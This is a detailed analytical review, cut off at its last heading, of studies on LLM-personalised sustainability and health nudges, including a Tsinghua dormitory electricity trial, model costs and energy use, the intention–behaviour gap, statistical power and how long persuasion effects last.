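Choosing the greener product was unusually easy in these studies. Halimeh and colleagues used fictional brand names and showed no prices or customer ratings, to keep these from influencing the choice. All four products suited the participant about equally well, and the greener ones cost nothing extra, even hypothetically. When options differ so little, a sentence about landfill can be enough to change the choice. Consistent with this explanation, participants rated the choice 0.84 points easier on a seven-point scale with framing. If the certified hotel had cost €20 more per night, framing would probably have had a smaller effect.

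The same LLM wrote personalised explanations in all four arms, so personalisation can't explain the differences between them. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the nudges may have worked for both coffee and hotels because they were part of personalised explanations, but did not test this against a generic text.

The nudge itself was also barely personalised. The LLM wrote one sentence about the customer's wishes and, as instructed, a green sentence about the product's attribute. Two people with different tastes in coffee could therefore read much the same thing about recyclable packaging. A shop could write one sentence by hand and print it beside every coffee with that packaging.

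Some evidence suggests that fixed text would work too. Halimeh and colleagues mention that two of them had earlier written unpersonalised explanations themselves and also saw greener choices. They also cite a recipe experiment in which LLM-written explanations steered people towards healthier food about as well as traffic-light labels, which are the same for everyone.

Fixed wording has even changed real purchases. In one part of Rodemeier's supermarket experiment, the shop told customers that it was paying for the extra carbon their offset covered. Quadrupling the amount of carbon raised demand for the offset by 22% with this message, but had no effect without it. An LLM could still save a shop with thousands of products a lot of writing.

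## Metered electricity and hot water in a five-week dormitory trial

After their survey at Tsinghua, Li and colleagues ran a field trial on the same campus that measured students' electricity and hot water use rather than their intentions. Over five weeks in the winter of 2024–25, electricity use fell by 32.4% from its earlier level in rooms where students received AI-written suggestions, compared with 14.1% where they received a plain usage report. This gap is very large for a nudge, but the estimate is imprecise, and the result for hot water is weaker.

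### How the system wrote a message

Before the trial, the researchers collected 3,219 public documents on saving electricity and hot water and had LLMs turn them into a library of tips. Each record in the library listed the behaviour, the appliance, the strategy (such as using something less often or at a lower temperature) and the text of the tip. The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen records by hand.

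Each week the system then went through the same steps for every student in the AI arm:

1. Usage analysis. The LLM described the student's recent electricity and shower use, the trend, and how both compared with participants of the same gender and level of study.
2. Profile. It updated a written summary of the student by answering four questions: what habits and motives the student had, which actions they were most likely to take up, which would save the most, and whether earlier messages had worked. It drew on a questionnaire, the usage records, the tips already sent and any comments the student had made.
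3. Tips. It retrieved two tips on electricity and two on hot water from the library, wrote two more of its own for each, and kept the best two for each.
4. Scenario and savings. It placed each tip in the student's daily routine, estimated the savings and translated them into something familiar.
5. Safety check. A researcher read all the suggestions before they went out, looking for anything unsafe, unhygienic or unethical. The researchers found no such problems and did not edit the text.
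6. Delivery. A chatbot on WeChat, which looked like an ordinary contact, sent the message as an image.

A Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, searched the library. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the first week's messages and its successor, o1, wrote the rest.

The finished message opened with the usage report and then gave the tips, each with its scenario and estimated savings. In the researchers' example, a student could take 30 seconds off each shower. At 30 litres a minute and five showers a week, this would supposedly save about 600 litres a month, enough for 200 medium cups of coffee.

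Neither figure is right:

0.5 minutes × 30 litres × 5 showers = 75 litres a week, or about 325 litres a month

600 litres / 200 cups = 3 litres per cup

The example illustrates the method and may not match any message a student received. But the safety check did not cover arithmetic, and errors like these are harder to keep out of hundreds of individual messages than out of a leaflet, where someone can check each number once.

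### Three arms and a baseline

The trial enrolled 233 dormitory students. For the first four weeks, they only reported their daily electricity meter readings and shower spending to the chatbot, which gave the researchers a baseline. Five weekly nudges followed, from 12 December 2024 to 16 January 2025, while the daily reporting continued.

| Arm | Students | Weekly message |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 77 | A link to a written usage report, which opened with a personal code |
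| Image report | 78 | The same information as an image in the chat, which opened with one tap |
| AI suggestions | 78 | The image report plus tips, scenarios and estimated savings |

The two image arms used the same format, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the added content. Comparing the text and image reports tests whether an easier format helps.

The LLM carried out the first step for all three arms, so it also produced the text and image reports. Students in every arm could ask the chatbot questions about saving energy whenever they liked. The trial therefore tests what the LLM's individual suggestions add to a usage report, not the effect of using AI or having a chatbot.

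The researchers randomly assigned students to arms, with constraints to balance the arms on three measures: how much students said they already saved, how much more they thought they could save, and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be. Students were not told that there were different arms until the trial had ended.

### A large saving in electricity

The percentages below compare electricity use during the five weeks of nudges with the average baseline, after adjusting for each student's own baseline, environmental attitudes and background. The kilowatt-hour (kWh) figures follow from the reported difference between the AI and text arms. That difference was 0.56 kWh a day, or 18.3 percentage points, which implies that the average room used about 3.1 kWh a day at baseline.

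| Arm | Saving from baseline | Saving per room per day |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 14.1% | about 0.4 kWh |
| Image report | 16.0% | about 0.5 kWh |
| AI suggestions | 32.4% | about 1.0 kWh |

The difference between the AI and text arms has a p-value of 0.014, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 kWh, or 4 to 33 percentage points. The AI arm outperformed the image arm by 16.4 points, or about 0.5 kWh. If that estimate is about as precise as the first, its p-value is around 0.03. The image arm did not do significantly better than the text arm.

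The result (p = 0.014) remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for two outcomes, electricity and hot water (threshold 0.025), but not after correcting for all six comparisons between arms (threshold 0.0083).

The 14.1% and 16.0% reductions don't show that usage reports work either, because the trial had no group without a nudge. Use could have fallen over those weeks for other reasons, such as exams or the weather. Everyone also read their own meter every day, which gave them much more feedback than a household gets from a monthly letter.

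### A smaller and less certain saving in hot water

The AI arm saved 9.8 percentage points more hot water than the text arm (p = 0.087). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the suggestions may have saved a good deal of hot water or none.

The trial does not show that the suggestions worked better for electricity than for hot water. The two results differ by only 8.5 points, and the uncertainty in each is large enough to produce a gap of that size by chance. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that hot water is harder to save because people give up comfort every time they take a shorter shower, but almost nothing when they switch off an unused light.

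The hot-water figures are the better measure in one respect, because they come from each student's own shower bills, while the electricity figures come from a meter that the whole room shares.

### When the savings appeared, and whether they lasted

Electricity savings appeared early in the AI arm. The researchers sorted students by the shape of their electricity use over the five weeks, and 39.1% of the AI arm counted as quick responders, compared with 19.6% of the image arm and 25.6% of the text arm. Gradual responders were rarer in the AI arm, at 13.0%, compared with 28.3% in the image arm and 18.6% in the text arm. Together, the two types made up 52% of the AI arm, 48% of the image arm and 44% of the text arm, so the AI suggestions seem to have affected how soon students saved electricity more than how many did.

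These percentages fit groups of only 43 to 46 students, so the quick responders numbered about 18, 9 and 11. The researchers say the patterns need replication in larger trials.

In total, 32.6% of the AI arm used more electricity than at baseline, compared with 37.2% of the text arm. This difference is small relative to the 18-point gap in average savings, so most of the gap must come from how much students' rooms saved or added rather than how many of them saved. A few rooms with very large changes could strongly influence it.

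For hot water, the advantage weakened in the later weeks. The weekly results are cumulative, so the week-five figure averages all five weeks and understates any fading. If an arm led by 20 points for four weeks and had no lead in the fifth, its cumulative lead would still be 16 points.

Five weeks is also a short time to judge a repeated nudge. A trial that ends after five reports could mostly measure the initial drop in electricity use that Allcott and Rogers saw before households' use rose again.

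Li and colleagues asked participants in the text and AI arms whether they had kept up their saving habits, once just after the last nudge and again three months later. These self-reports have the same weaknesses as stated intentions, and the daily usage data end in January. The researchers acknowledge that the trial does not establish whether any effects last in the long term.

### Engagement with the chatbot

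Students in the AI arm also engaged more with the chatbot and kept replying for longer. To count as engaged, a student had to open only one report and send one text reply in five weeks. A message with four suggestions gives people more to reply to than a chart does, so some of this difference would be expected even if the suggestions saved no electricity or hot water.

Engagement might still contribute to the savings, because a student who reports and replies more often may think more about electricity, whatever the tips contain. The researchers adjusted for the number and length of replies and for how often students reported their usage. The savings remained, so they conclude that simple differences in engagement are unlikely to explain the result. The check is useful but not decisive, because the messages had affected engagement. OceanChat's adjustment for how much people liked the animal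 has the same problem.

### A small trial can only find large effects

The sample was small for detecting the effects nudges usually have, which are a few percentage points. Judging by the reported p-value, the electricity comparison has a standard error of about 7.4 points, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 21 points and a far lower chance of detecting a typical effect.

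The 18.3-point estimate could be much larger than the true effect. Suppose the suggestions really save an extra 5 points, which would still be excellent compared with the roughly 2% saved by home energy reports. A trial of this size would produce a significant result in favour of the suggestions only about one time in ten, and the estimate would then have to be at least 14.5 points, almost three times the true saving.

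Some features of the trial do favour a large effect. Volunteers who were already tracking their use received weekly messages with tips specific to their own appliances. Students may also find it easier than families to change how they use a room. Even so, the true gain is probably well below 18 points. Detecting a 5-point gain with the same methods would take about 1,900 students with usable data across two arms.

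### Missing students and self-entered readings

Of the 233 students, the researchers analysed 169 for electricity and 166 for hot water, so each analysis left out more than a quarter. They excluded anyone with more than 40% of their daily entries missing or invalid during the nudge period. Entries could be invalid because they were implausible or changed too much from week to week. Whoever cleaned the data did not know which arm a student was in, and the arms lost similar shares of students.

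Although the arms lost similar shares of students, the students who left may have differed between arms. For example, some in the AI arm might have ignored the tips and stopped reporting because the messages made them feel guilty, while those who left the text arm were just busy. The researchers calculated Lee bounds to see how much this could matter. This method removes the heaviest or lightest users from the arm that kept more of its participants until both arms have kept the same share, which gives a worst and a best case. In the worst case, the AI arm still saved electricity compared with both other arms. For hot water, this held fully only against the text arm.

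The bounds partly address the objection. They assume that being in a particular arm could push students in only one direction, either towards staying or towards leaving. When two arms lose almost the same share of students, few have to be removed from the comparison, so the bounds are narrow whether or not the missing students in the two arms were alike.

The readings have another weakness, which is that students typed them in themselves. A student who had received a month of friendly advice might have been tempted to shade the numbers. Several facts make this less worrying for electricity:

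- A meter counts upwards. Anyone who enters too low a figure one day will show extra use the next, unless they keep up the deception until the end.
- A weekly consistency check flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity records it could compare.
- In a separate four-week pilot, the researchers compared typed figures with screenshots and found no systematic discrepancies.

The main trial dropped the screenshots to spare students effort. Only about 30% of the hot water records allowed a similar consistency check. A utility with smart meters would not have this problem.

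### Shared meters and friends

At most one student per room took part, so roommates were never in different arms of the trial. But each room's meter measured the combined use of all two to four residents, most of whom had not enrolled.

The participant's own habits therefore can't easily explain the size of the saving. In a room of three that uses 3.1 kWh a day, an equal share is about 1 kWh, and the AI arm's rooms saved about that entire share from baseline. Participants may have switched off things that everyone used, such as the lights or the air conditioner, or passed the tips on to their roommates. Either would be a real benefit of the nudge. But the reading would also fall if roommates were away for a few days. Randomisation evens this out on average, but with about 56 rooms in each arm, a few half-empty ones could change the result.

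The researchers recruited partly through students' acquaintances. Friends could therefore compare messages, so the researchers asked students who else they were joining with and put those friends in the same arm. That gave 203 units to randomise, of which 180 were single students. Friends nobody named could still have talked, but a tip that spreads from the AI arm to the text arm makes the two more alike, so this would probably hide part of an effect rather than create one. The recruitment is a bigger problem for generalising the result, because these students agreed to report their use every day for nine weeks, which most electricity customers would not do.

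Students in the same circle of friends may also behave alike, in which case a sample of 169 provides less information than 169 independent students would. The researchers recalculated the uncertainty treating each circle as a unit, and shuffled the arm labels 3,000 times to see how often chance alone would give such a result. They also ran the analysis without adjusting for students' backgrounds, and with a model that compares each student with their own earlier use and removes changes common to everyone in a given week. All these checks showed an electricity saving, generally of similar size, though the estimate from the last model was less precise.

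The checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one choice of statistical method, but they can't make up for the small sample, and they all use data from a single winter at one university. Students might save more energy in summer by using less air conditioning, or save less if they are unwilling to put up with the heat.

### Several ingredients at once

The AI arm differed from the image arm in four of the five ingredients that a personalised AI nudge can contain. Its students got advice, and that advice took account of personal details, used scenarios and familiar comparisons, and changed from week to week. The fifth ingredient, conversation, was available to all students. As in the survey, no arm received fixed tips, so personalisation may explain little of the saving.

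Li and colleagues counted keywords and found that the AI arm's messages had more words about planning, appliances and actions. This confirms that the messages differed as intended, but any list of energy tips would contain more of these words than a usage report.

They argue that the LLM's distinctive contribution may be adapting its advice each week to whatever students type about their circumstances. Their trial did not compare these adapted messages with fixed ones. They also concede that a large enough set of rules and templates could in principle produce much the same core content.

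A follow-up trial could keep the whole system and randomise only one step. For example, one arm could get tips that the LLM had chosen for another student, with the same layout, scenarios and estimates. If those students saved as much as students who got tips chosen for them, the savings would not depend on the personal details.

### What the messages cost

The trial's messages cost more than they saved. Using the model cost about US$8 per student over the five weeks, for roughly 182,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLM companies charge for), while the utility savings were worth about US$2.

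Prices have fallen a lot since then. OpenAI's *o1* model page lists the trial's main model at US$15 per million input tokens and US$60 per million output tokens, and marks the versions the researchers used as deprecated. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6.2 Sol at US$2 for input and US$10 for output. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model for simpler tasks, came out in September at US$0.10 and US$0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

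The table shows what 182,000 tokens would cost if all of them were output, which is the most expensive case.

| Model | Highest cost per student for five weeks |
|---|---|
| o1 (used in the trial) | $10.92 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $7.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.09 |

With Sol, the messages would now cost about as much as they save, and with Luna they would cost a few per cent of the savings. OpenAI also takes 40% off for requests that can wait up to eight hours, as a weekly message can. These figures assume that the newer models would need as many tokens as o1 and that their messages would save as much. There is no obvious reason to expect worse tips from Sol than from the older o1, but nobody has repeated the trial with Sol or Luna.

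Staff time may now be the larger expense. The AI arm alone required about 390 messages, and a researcher read the suggestions in every one. If that took two minutes per message at US$20 an hour, it would add US$3.33 per student, more than the savings on electricity and hot water. A utility company with a million customers could not read every message and would have to rely on automatic checks and samples.

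The financial result also depends on how much electricity there is to save. A dormitory room that uses 3 kWh a day offers little. The household from the beginning of this report uses 310 kWh a month. If an AI-written letter saved it 2% more than the standard letter, the extra saving would be US$1.24 a month at 20 cents per kWh, while one message from Sol would cost at most 36 cents. Even a small effect could therefore justify the model's cost in an ordinary home, provided it came on top of the effect of a good fixed letter.

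### Energy used and energy saved

The AI messages are unlikely to have used more electricity than they saved. The AI arm saved 0.56 kWh a day more per room than the text arm, or 19.6 kWh over 35 days.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) puts a typical query to a large model at about 0.31 watt-hours, close to the 0.34 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disclosed. Energy use rises roughly in proportion to the length of the output. If a typical answer is 300 tokens long, which is an assumption, then 182,000 tokens are equivalent to about 600 answers:

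600 × 0.31 watt-hours = about 0.19 kWh, or 1% of the 19.6 kWh saved

Some published estimates of energy use per query are much higher, up to 2.25 watt-hours for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The same paper argues that such estimates ignore how companies run these models in practice and are 4 to 20 times too high. At 2.25 watt-hours per query, the messages would have used about 1.4 kWh, or 7% of the saving.

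If the real saving were only an extra 2% of a dormitory room's electricity, it would come to 2.1 kWh over five weeks. The model's energy use would offset 9% of that by the lower estimate and about two-thirds by the higher one.

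## What stated intentions can and cannot show

Most of the trials so far asked people what they intended to do, usually within minutes of the nudge. Their answers predict behaviour moderately well. But people can rate their intentions higher without becoming more determined to act, and in several AI studies much or all of the initial change had disappeared within weeks. Many of the trials were also too small to show whether one nudge was slightly better than another.

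### The intention–behaviour gap

In 2025 two groups of researchers argued in the journal PNAS about whether changing climate intentions is worthwhile. The argument began with an online experiment in which Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*) randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to a control group or to one of 17 short interventions. Some people wrote a letter for a child close to them to read as an adult. Others read about carbon footprints or planned how to drive less. The interventions that made people think about the future raised intentions to act the most, and the best interventions clearly outperformed carbon-footprint information.

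Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) objected in *Expressing intentions is not climate action* that the experiment had not measured any action, despite its title. They called the relationship between intentions and behaviour poor, citing reviews (one by the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb) in which intentions explain about 18 to 28% of the variance in behaviour. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) called the relationship moderately strong in *Reply to Dablander et al*, citing correlations (r) of 0.43 to 0.51.

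These are nearly the same figures, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation:

0.43² = 0.18

0.51² = 0.26

If intentions and behaviour both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that about two-thirds of people with above-average intentions also did more than average, compared with half if the two were unrelated. Intentions are therefore informative, but a poor guide to what any one person will do.

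A correlation does not measure how far people fall short of their intentions. If everyone did half of what they intended, the correlation would still be 1. Counts of who followed through can be much more discouraging. Dablander and colleagues cite a study in which only 12.8% of the households that intended to protect themselves against heat stress did so. They also mention a survey of almost 16,000 young people, 52% of whom said they would join protests, and estimate from their own experience of protests that attendance is at least a thousand times smaller.

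Sinclair and colleagues reply that protests are a hard case because they take effort and can lead to injury or prosecution. The gap between intention and behaviour is smaller when people feel able to act, and the correlation between the two is 0.53 for eating less meat. This is reasonable, and it suggests that intentions to switch off lights predict behaviour better than intentions to protest. Buying a heat pump is probably closer in difficulty to protesting.

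### Is it worth changing intentions?

The more important disagreement is about interventions. People who intend to cycle do cycle more than others, but many of them already own a bicycle and like using it. Persuading someone else to answer 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale may not make them cycle more. Dablander and colleagues therefore argue that even a very strong correlation between intentions and behaviour across people would not show that raising intentions changes behaviour. Researchers would have to show that interventions with larger effects on intentions also have larger effects on behaviour, and Dablander and colleagues say nobody has done so. They expect the 17 interventions would rank differently if the outcome were behaviour.

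Sinclair and colleagues say meta-analyses have already found this link, with effects on intentions "robustly associated" with effects on behaviour. However, the reviews they cite cover behaviour in general, so the evidence for climate action in particular is thinner. Their original paper also contains some support for their critics, because it describes the earlier 63-country experiment, in which none of the 11 interventions increased climate action and several reduced it. Some of the interventions that most increased sharing of climate information reduced action. Sharing information is not the same as intending to act, but the result shows how much a ranking of interventions can depend on the outcome measured.

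The strongest argument in the reply is that measuring what thousands of people do over several months is expensive, and Sinclair and colleagues could not have done it for 17 interventions and all the behaviours they were interested in. They propose testing intentions first and then testing the best interventions on behaviour, which they have begun to do. Their critics, Dablander and colleagues, had cited a video that strengthened people's belief that they could make a difference, although only 2% went on to take any real-world action. Sinclair and colleagues point out that the video had not raised intentions either, so it did not show a gap between intentions and action.

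Testing intentions first is a sensible way to save money if someone does go on to test behaviour, but it will miss some useful nudges. A reminder that arrives just as someone is about to start the tumble dryer may save electricity without changing their intentions, because they already meant to use the dryer less.

Behaviour will also usually change less than intentions do. Suppose a nudge raises intentions by d = 0.18, roughly the gain from the AI suggestions in the Tsinghua survey. If the nudge works only through intentions, and the correlation of 0.5 between intentions and behaviour is entirely causal, behaviour would change by about d = 0.09. If habits or circumstances explain part of the correlation, the change would be smaller.

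### How answers can move without any change in resolve

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. They can guess easily when a chatbot has just asked them what stops them from living more sustainably, especially if they rated the same intentions a few minutes earlier. Remshard and colleagues warn that placing a scripted conversation between two identical questionnaires invites demand effects. In their own experiment, participants started the conversation themselves to learn about climate actions and did not know that a knowledge test would follow.

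A longer delay between the questionnaires also helps. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV). According to the trial's first report, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), parents rated their intentions in one survey and used the chatbot in another, typically two weeks later. By then most had probably forgotten their exact answers. In a test of whether AI beats fixed text, the most useful safeguard is a fixed text that argues just as openly for the same thing, so that people in both arms can guess the study's aim equally well.

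Social desirability is the wish to give an answer that looks good, regardless of what the researchers hope for. It distorts a comparison between two arms if one nudge makes people keener to look good than the other does, as a conversation with an unhappy seahorse might. Researchers can guard against this by including an outcome that requires money or effort. Sehgal and colleagues let parents give up to half of their survey payment to an immunisation charity, and counted how many Americans clicked on a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy. Neither the chatbots nor official health information increased donations or clicks, although all of them raised intentions. The higher intentions may still have been sincere, because a parent may prefer to book with the family doctor.

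People may also respond to the novelty of talking to an AI. Researchers can control for this by giving every group an AI conversation. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, did this with 1,947 people who had reservations about climate change or climate action. One of three groups discussed their reservations with an LLM. The other two talked to it about something irrelevant, and one of these then read a fixed text about the scientific consensus. Discussing their reservations with the LLM increased people's willingness to make sacrifices for the climate more than the fixed text did. Novelty can't easily explain this difference, because both groups had talked to the LLM.

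Another guard is to vary what people believe they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, some participants believed that the LLM was a human expert, while others knew it was an AI. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the two labels. A later analysis found the data about 500,000 times as probable under a model in which neither the label nor the LLM's writing style mattered as under a fuller model that included their effects. The comparison penalises the fuller model for several extra terms, so this ratio overstates the evidence about the label alone, but it still makes it unlikely that the AI label caused the fall in belief. This result may not carry over to intentions to save electricity, so mentioning an LLM in the Tsinghua survey's question could still have affected people's answers.

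High starting ratings cause the opposite problem, because resolve can grow while the answer stays the same. Someone who has already chosen 5 out of 5 can't go higher, so only people who started lower can raise the average. This may have happened in the experiment by Remshard and colleagues, who recruited only people alarmed about climate change. Support for climate policies was between 84.6 and 85.8 in all four arms, on a scale that appears to run to 100. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots failed to persuade. Researchers can avoid the problem by recruiting people with room to change, as Sehgal and colleagues did. The parents in their study began with an average likelihood of vaccinating of 28 out of 100.

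Finally, a study with many outcomes, such as the MIT experiment, is prone to false positives. Besides correcting the p-values, researchers can choose one main outcome in advance or combine the outcomes into an index. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. In that experiment, 935 climate sceptics read a newspaper article about either climate change or an unrelated topic. Those who read about climate change scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on belief in the urgency of the problem, but only 0.07 higher on an index that also covered policy support, personal action and donations. Reporting only the urgency result would have made the articles seem about three times as effective.

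### What 300 people per arm can detect

Even with perfect questions, a small study can't detect a small difference. With n people in each arm, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result (p below 0.05), the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 of these take it to the significance threshold, and the other 0.84 ensure that about four results in five fall above the threshold. This gives a simple rule:

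d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / d², or about 16/d² people per arm

For d = 0.1, the rule gives about 1,600 people per arm, four times as many as for d = 0.2. The table applies the rule to comparisons from earlier sections.

| Comparison | People per arm | Smallest d with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, survey: AI suggestions or usage statistics alone | about 470 | 0.18 |
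| Powdthavee and colleagues: own child's letter or stranger's letter | about 500 | 0.18 |
| Doudkin and colleagues: personalised chat or fixed statement | about 375 | 0.21 |
| Remshard and colleagues: personalised or ordinary chatbot | about 300 | 0.23 |

Adjusting for people's earlier answers improves these figures, perhaps to 0.12 in the MIT experiment by Doudkin and colleagues. But none of the four could reliably detect a difference of 0.1, and the true gain from personal details may be far smaller. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100. Assuming the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, that is d = 0.017. By the rule, detecting an effect that small would take about 55,000 people per arm.

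The intention–behaviour gap makes effects on behaviour harder to detect than effects on intentions. If a gain of 0.2 in intentions becomes a gain of 0.1 in behaviour, the behavioural trial needs four times as many people. This is one reason to test intentions first.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A non-significant result may mean that two nudges work equally well, or that the study was too small to tell them apart. Remshard and colleagues observed a difference of d = 0.14 between their personalised and ordinary chatbots. If that is the true difference, an experiment of the same size would fail to produce a significant result about six times in ten.

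Showing that one nudge beats another also requires comparing them directly, even when only one differs significantly from the control group. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes an experiment with several talking AI avatars. Only the beluga whale produced significantly greener attitudes than no intervention immediately afterwards, and only the beluga significantly affected product choice in a later session. But direct comparisons did not establish that it outperformed all the other avatars.

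An equivalence test deals with this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, such as d = 0.1. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and conclude that the nudges are practically equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. (It is a 90% interval because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

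For the two chatbots, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.28. The ordinary test found no significant difference between them, but they also fail the equivalence test by a wide margin. They could not have passed the equivalence test with 300 people per arm, because the interval extends about 0.13 on either side of the estimate and would go beyond 0.1 even if the two averages were identical. If there is truly no difference, a study would need about 1,700 people per arm to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 0.1.

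The letters from the future come closer to equivalence. The interval for the effect of the child's letter on policy support, compared with the stranger's, runs from about −0.13 to 0.07. The lower end is just outside the limit, so the letters are not quite equivalent by this standard. But someone deciding whether to pay for personalisation only needs to know whether the personalised letter is better, and the interval rules out an advantage of 0.1 or more.

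In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, official material raised intentions by d = 0.53 compared with no message, and the better of the two chatbots raised them by 0.48. The trial's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that the interesting question is whether a chatbot does better than existing material, and that "In our study, it didn't." If the comparison between the two is about as precise as these estimates, its 95% interval runs from the chatbot being 0.22 worse to 0.12 better. That is good evidence against a large advantage for the chatbot, but it does not show that the two are equally good.

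The choice of 0.1 is also debatable, since a smaller gain may be enough if the nudge is cheap. Researchers should therefore choose the limit before they see the results and justify it by the nudge's cost.

### Vaccination intentions after 45 days

Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to four groups and followed them for 45 days. One group received no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading 589 to 680 words of official health information. The other two spent at least three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and kept its replies short and conversational for the other. Both chatbots received the parent's main reason for hesitating, so the trial compared a personalised conversation with a good fixed text.

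All three interventions raised intentions at first. The usual-style chatbot added about 10 points on the 100-point scale in the first report of the trial, which covered 930 parents, and the conversational one added 7. The official text added about 12. (The values of d look large partly because Sehgal and colleagues divided by the spread that remained after accounting for earlier answers, about 23 points. The full spread was about 35, which would make the usual-style chatbot's gain about 0.3.)

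After 45 days, only parents who had read the official text still had detectably higher intentions than those who had received no message. The difference was 7.4 points, about 60% of the original gain. Parents who had used the conversational chatbot were only 1.8 points above those who had received no message, and 5.6 points below those who had read the official text. The chatbot's effect had therefore shrunk, so the loss of participants does not fully explain why it was no longer detectable.

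It is less certain when the gains disappeared. In the first report, neither chatbot showed a significant effect after 15 days. But in the published analysis, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the conversational chatbot still did better than no message after 15 days.

No intervention increased the number of parents who said they had had their child vaccinated. This is weak evidence of an intention–behaviour gap, because the intention question was about vaccination within 12 months. Taken literally, a lead of 7.4 points would mean 7.4 extra vaccinations per 100 families in a year, or about one in the first 45 days if they were spread evenly. A trial with a few hundred parents per arm is too small to detect that difference. The researchers suggest that the study may have been too short, and that parents also need time, money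 and access to a doctor.

Parents had to spend three minutes on the fixed text, an advantage it might not have elsewhere. In another trial that Sehgal and colleagues discuss, parents had to spend only one minute with a brochure but talked to a chatbot for 12 minutes on average, and the chatbot did better by about 4 points. A household can throw an energy letter away after five seconds, so a chatbot may have a bigger advantage outside an experiment if people are willing to talk to it.

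### Why some effects last longer

Studies of AI conversations about climate and politics differ on how much of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports following up with 2,782 people after a median of 10 months. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland studied climate sceptics who had talked to ChatGPT, and Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the changes as small, inconsistent and prone to fade.

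| Study | What the conversation changed | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsey and colleagues | Climate scepticism | 2 weeks | None |
| Czarnek and colleagues | Reservations about climate change | 1 month | 35–40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Vaccination intentions | 45 days | None detectable |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Attitudes | 10 months | 14% |

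The effects in the two climate studies probably faded at different rates. If an effect fell by the same proportion each day and was at 36% of its initial size after a month, about 62% would remain after two weeks, when Hornsey and colleagues' effect had gone. This may be because Czarnek and colleagues asked people to name their main reservation, had the LLM address it and then measured that reservation. Hornsey and colleagues measured scepticism in general, which one conversation may not change for long. Chance may also have contributed, because a small initial effect is hard to track as it shrinks.

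Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generative AI’s potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms*, tested three-round conversations with ChatGPT on people who opposed wind farms. In two experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, the conversations reduced belief in false claims and increased policy support. Some of the effects faded, and the conversations were not always more effective than fixed information.

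Most of these figures describe attitudes, but attitudes, intentions and behaviour may all fade at different rates. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI still had a detectable effect on attitudes after 10 months, but in a separate experiment it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

The fading of a nudge's effect matters less when a new nudge arrives every week. At the rate of fading in Czarnek and colleagues' study, about four-fifths of a message's effect would remain when the next one arrived, though people might also grow tired of the messages. A trial of weekly energy advice could check how well the effect lasts by asking about intentions just before each new message instead of just after it.

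## Which people respond

Nobody yet knows which people respond most to personalised AI nudges. The two Tsinghua studies offer the most detailed predictions, but these conflict. Students with weaker beliefs about conservation and tighter budgets seemed to respond more in the survey, while those with stronger beliefs and more money seemed to respond more in the dormitory trial. Both results are statistical models' predictions of the effect on each person, not observed changes.

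### Subgroups and interaction tests

The simplest way to find out who responds is to split the sample and calculate the effect in each part, but comparing the p-values doesn't show whether the effects differ. An interaction test does this by estimating the difference between them and how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. Suppose a nudge raises intentions by 0.30 points among men (p = 0.01) and by 0.15 among women (p = 0.15). If the true effects were equal, a difference of 0.15 points or more would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.34), so these results don't show that the nudge works only for men.

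Testing whether a nudge affects some groups more than others (an interaction test) takes a large sample. If a sample is half men and half women, the difference between the nudge's effects on the two groups has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

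Searching through many traits produces false positives, just as testing many outcomes does. In *The State of Applied Econometrics*, Athey and Imbens (2016) note that medical researchers have long compared subgroups and that critics often object because of the risk of false positives.

### How a causal forest works

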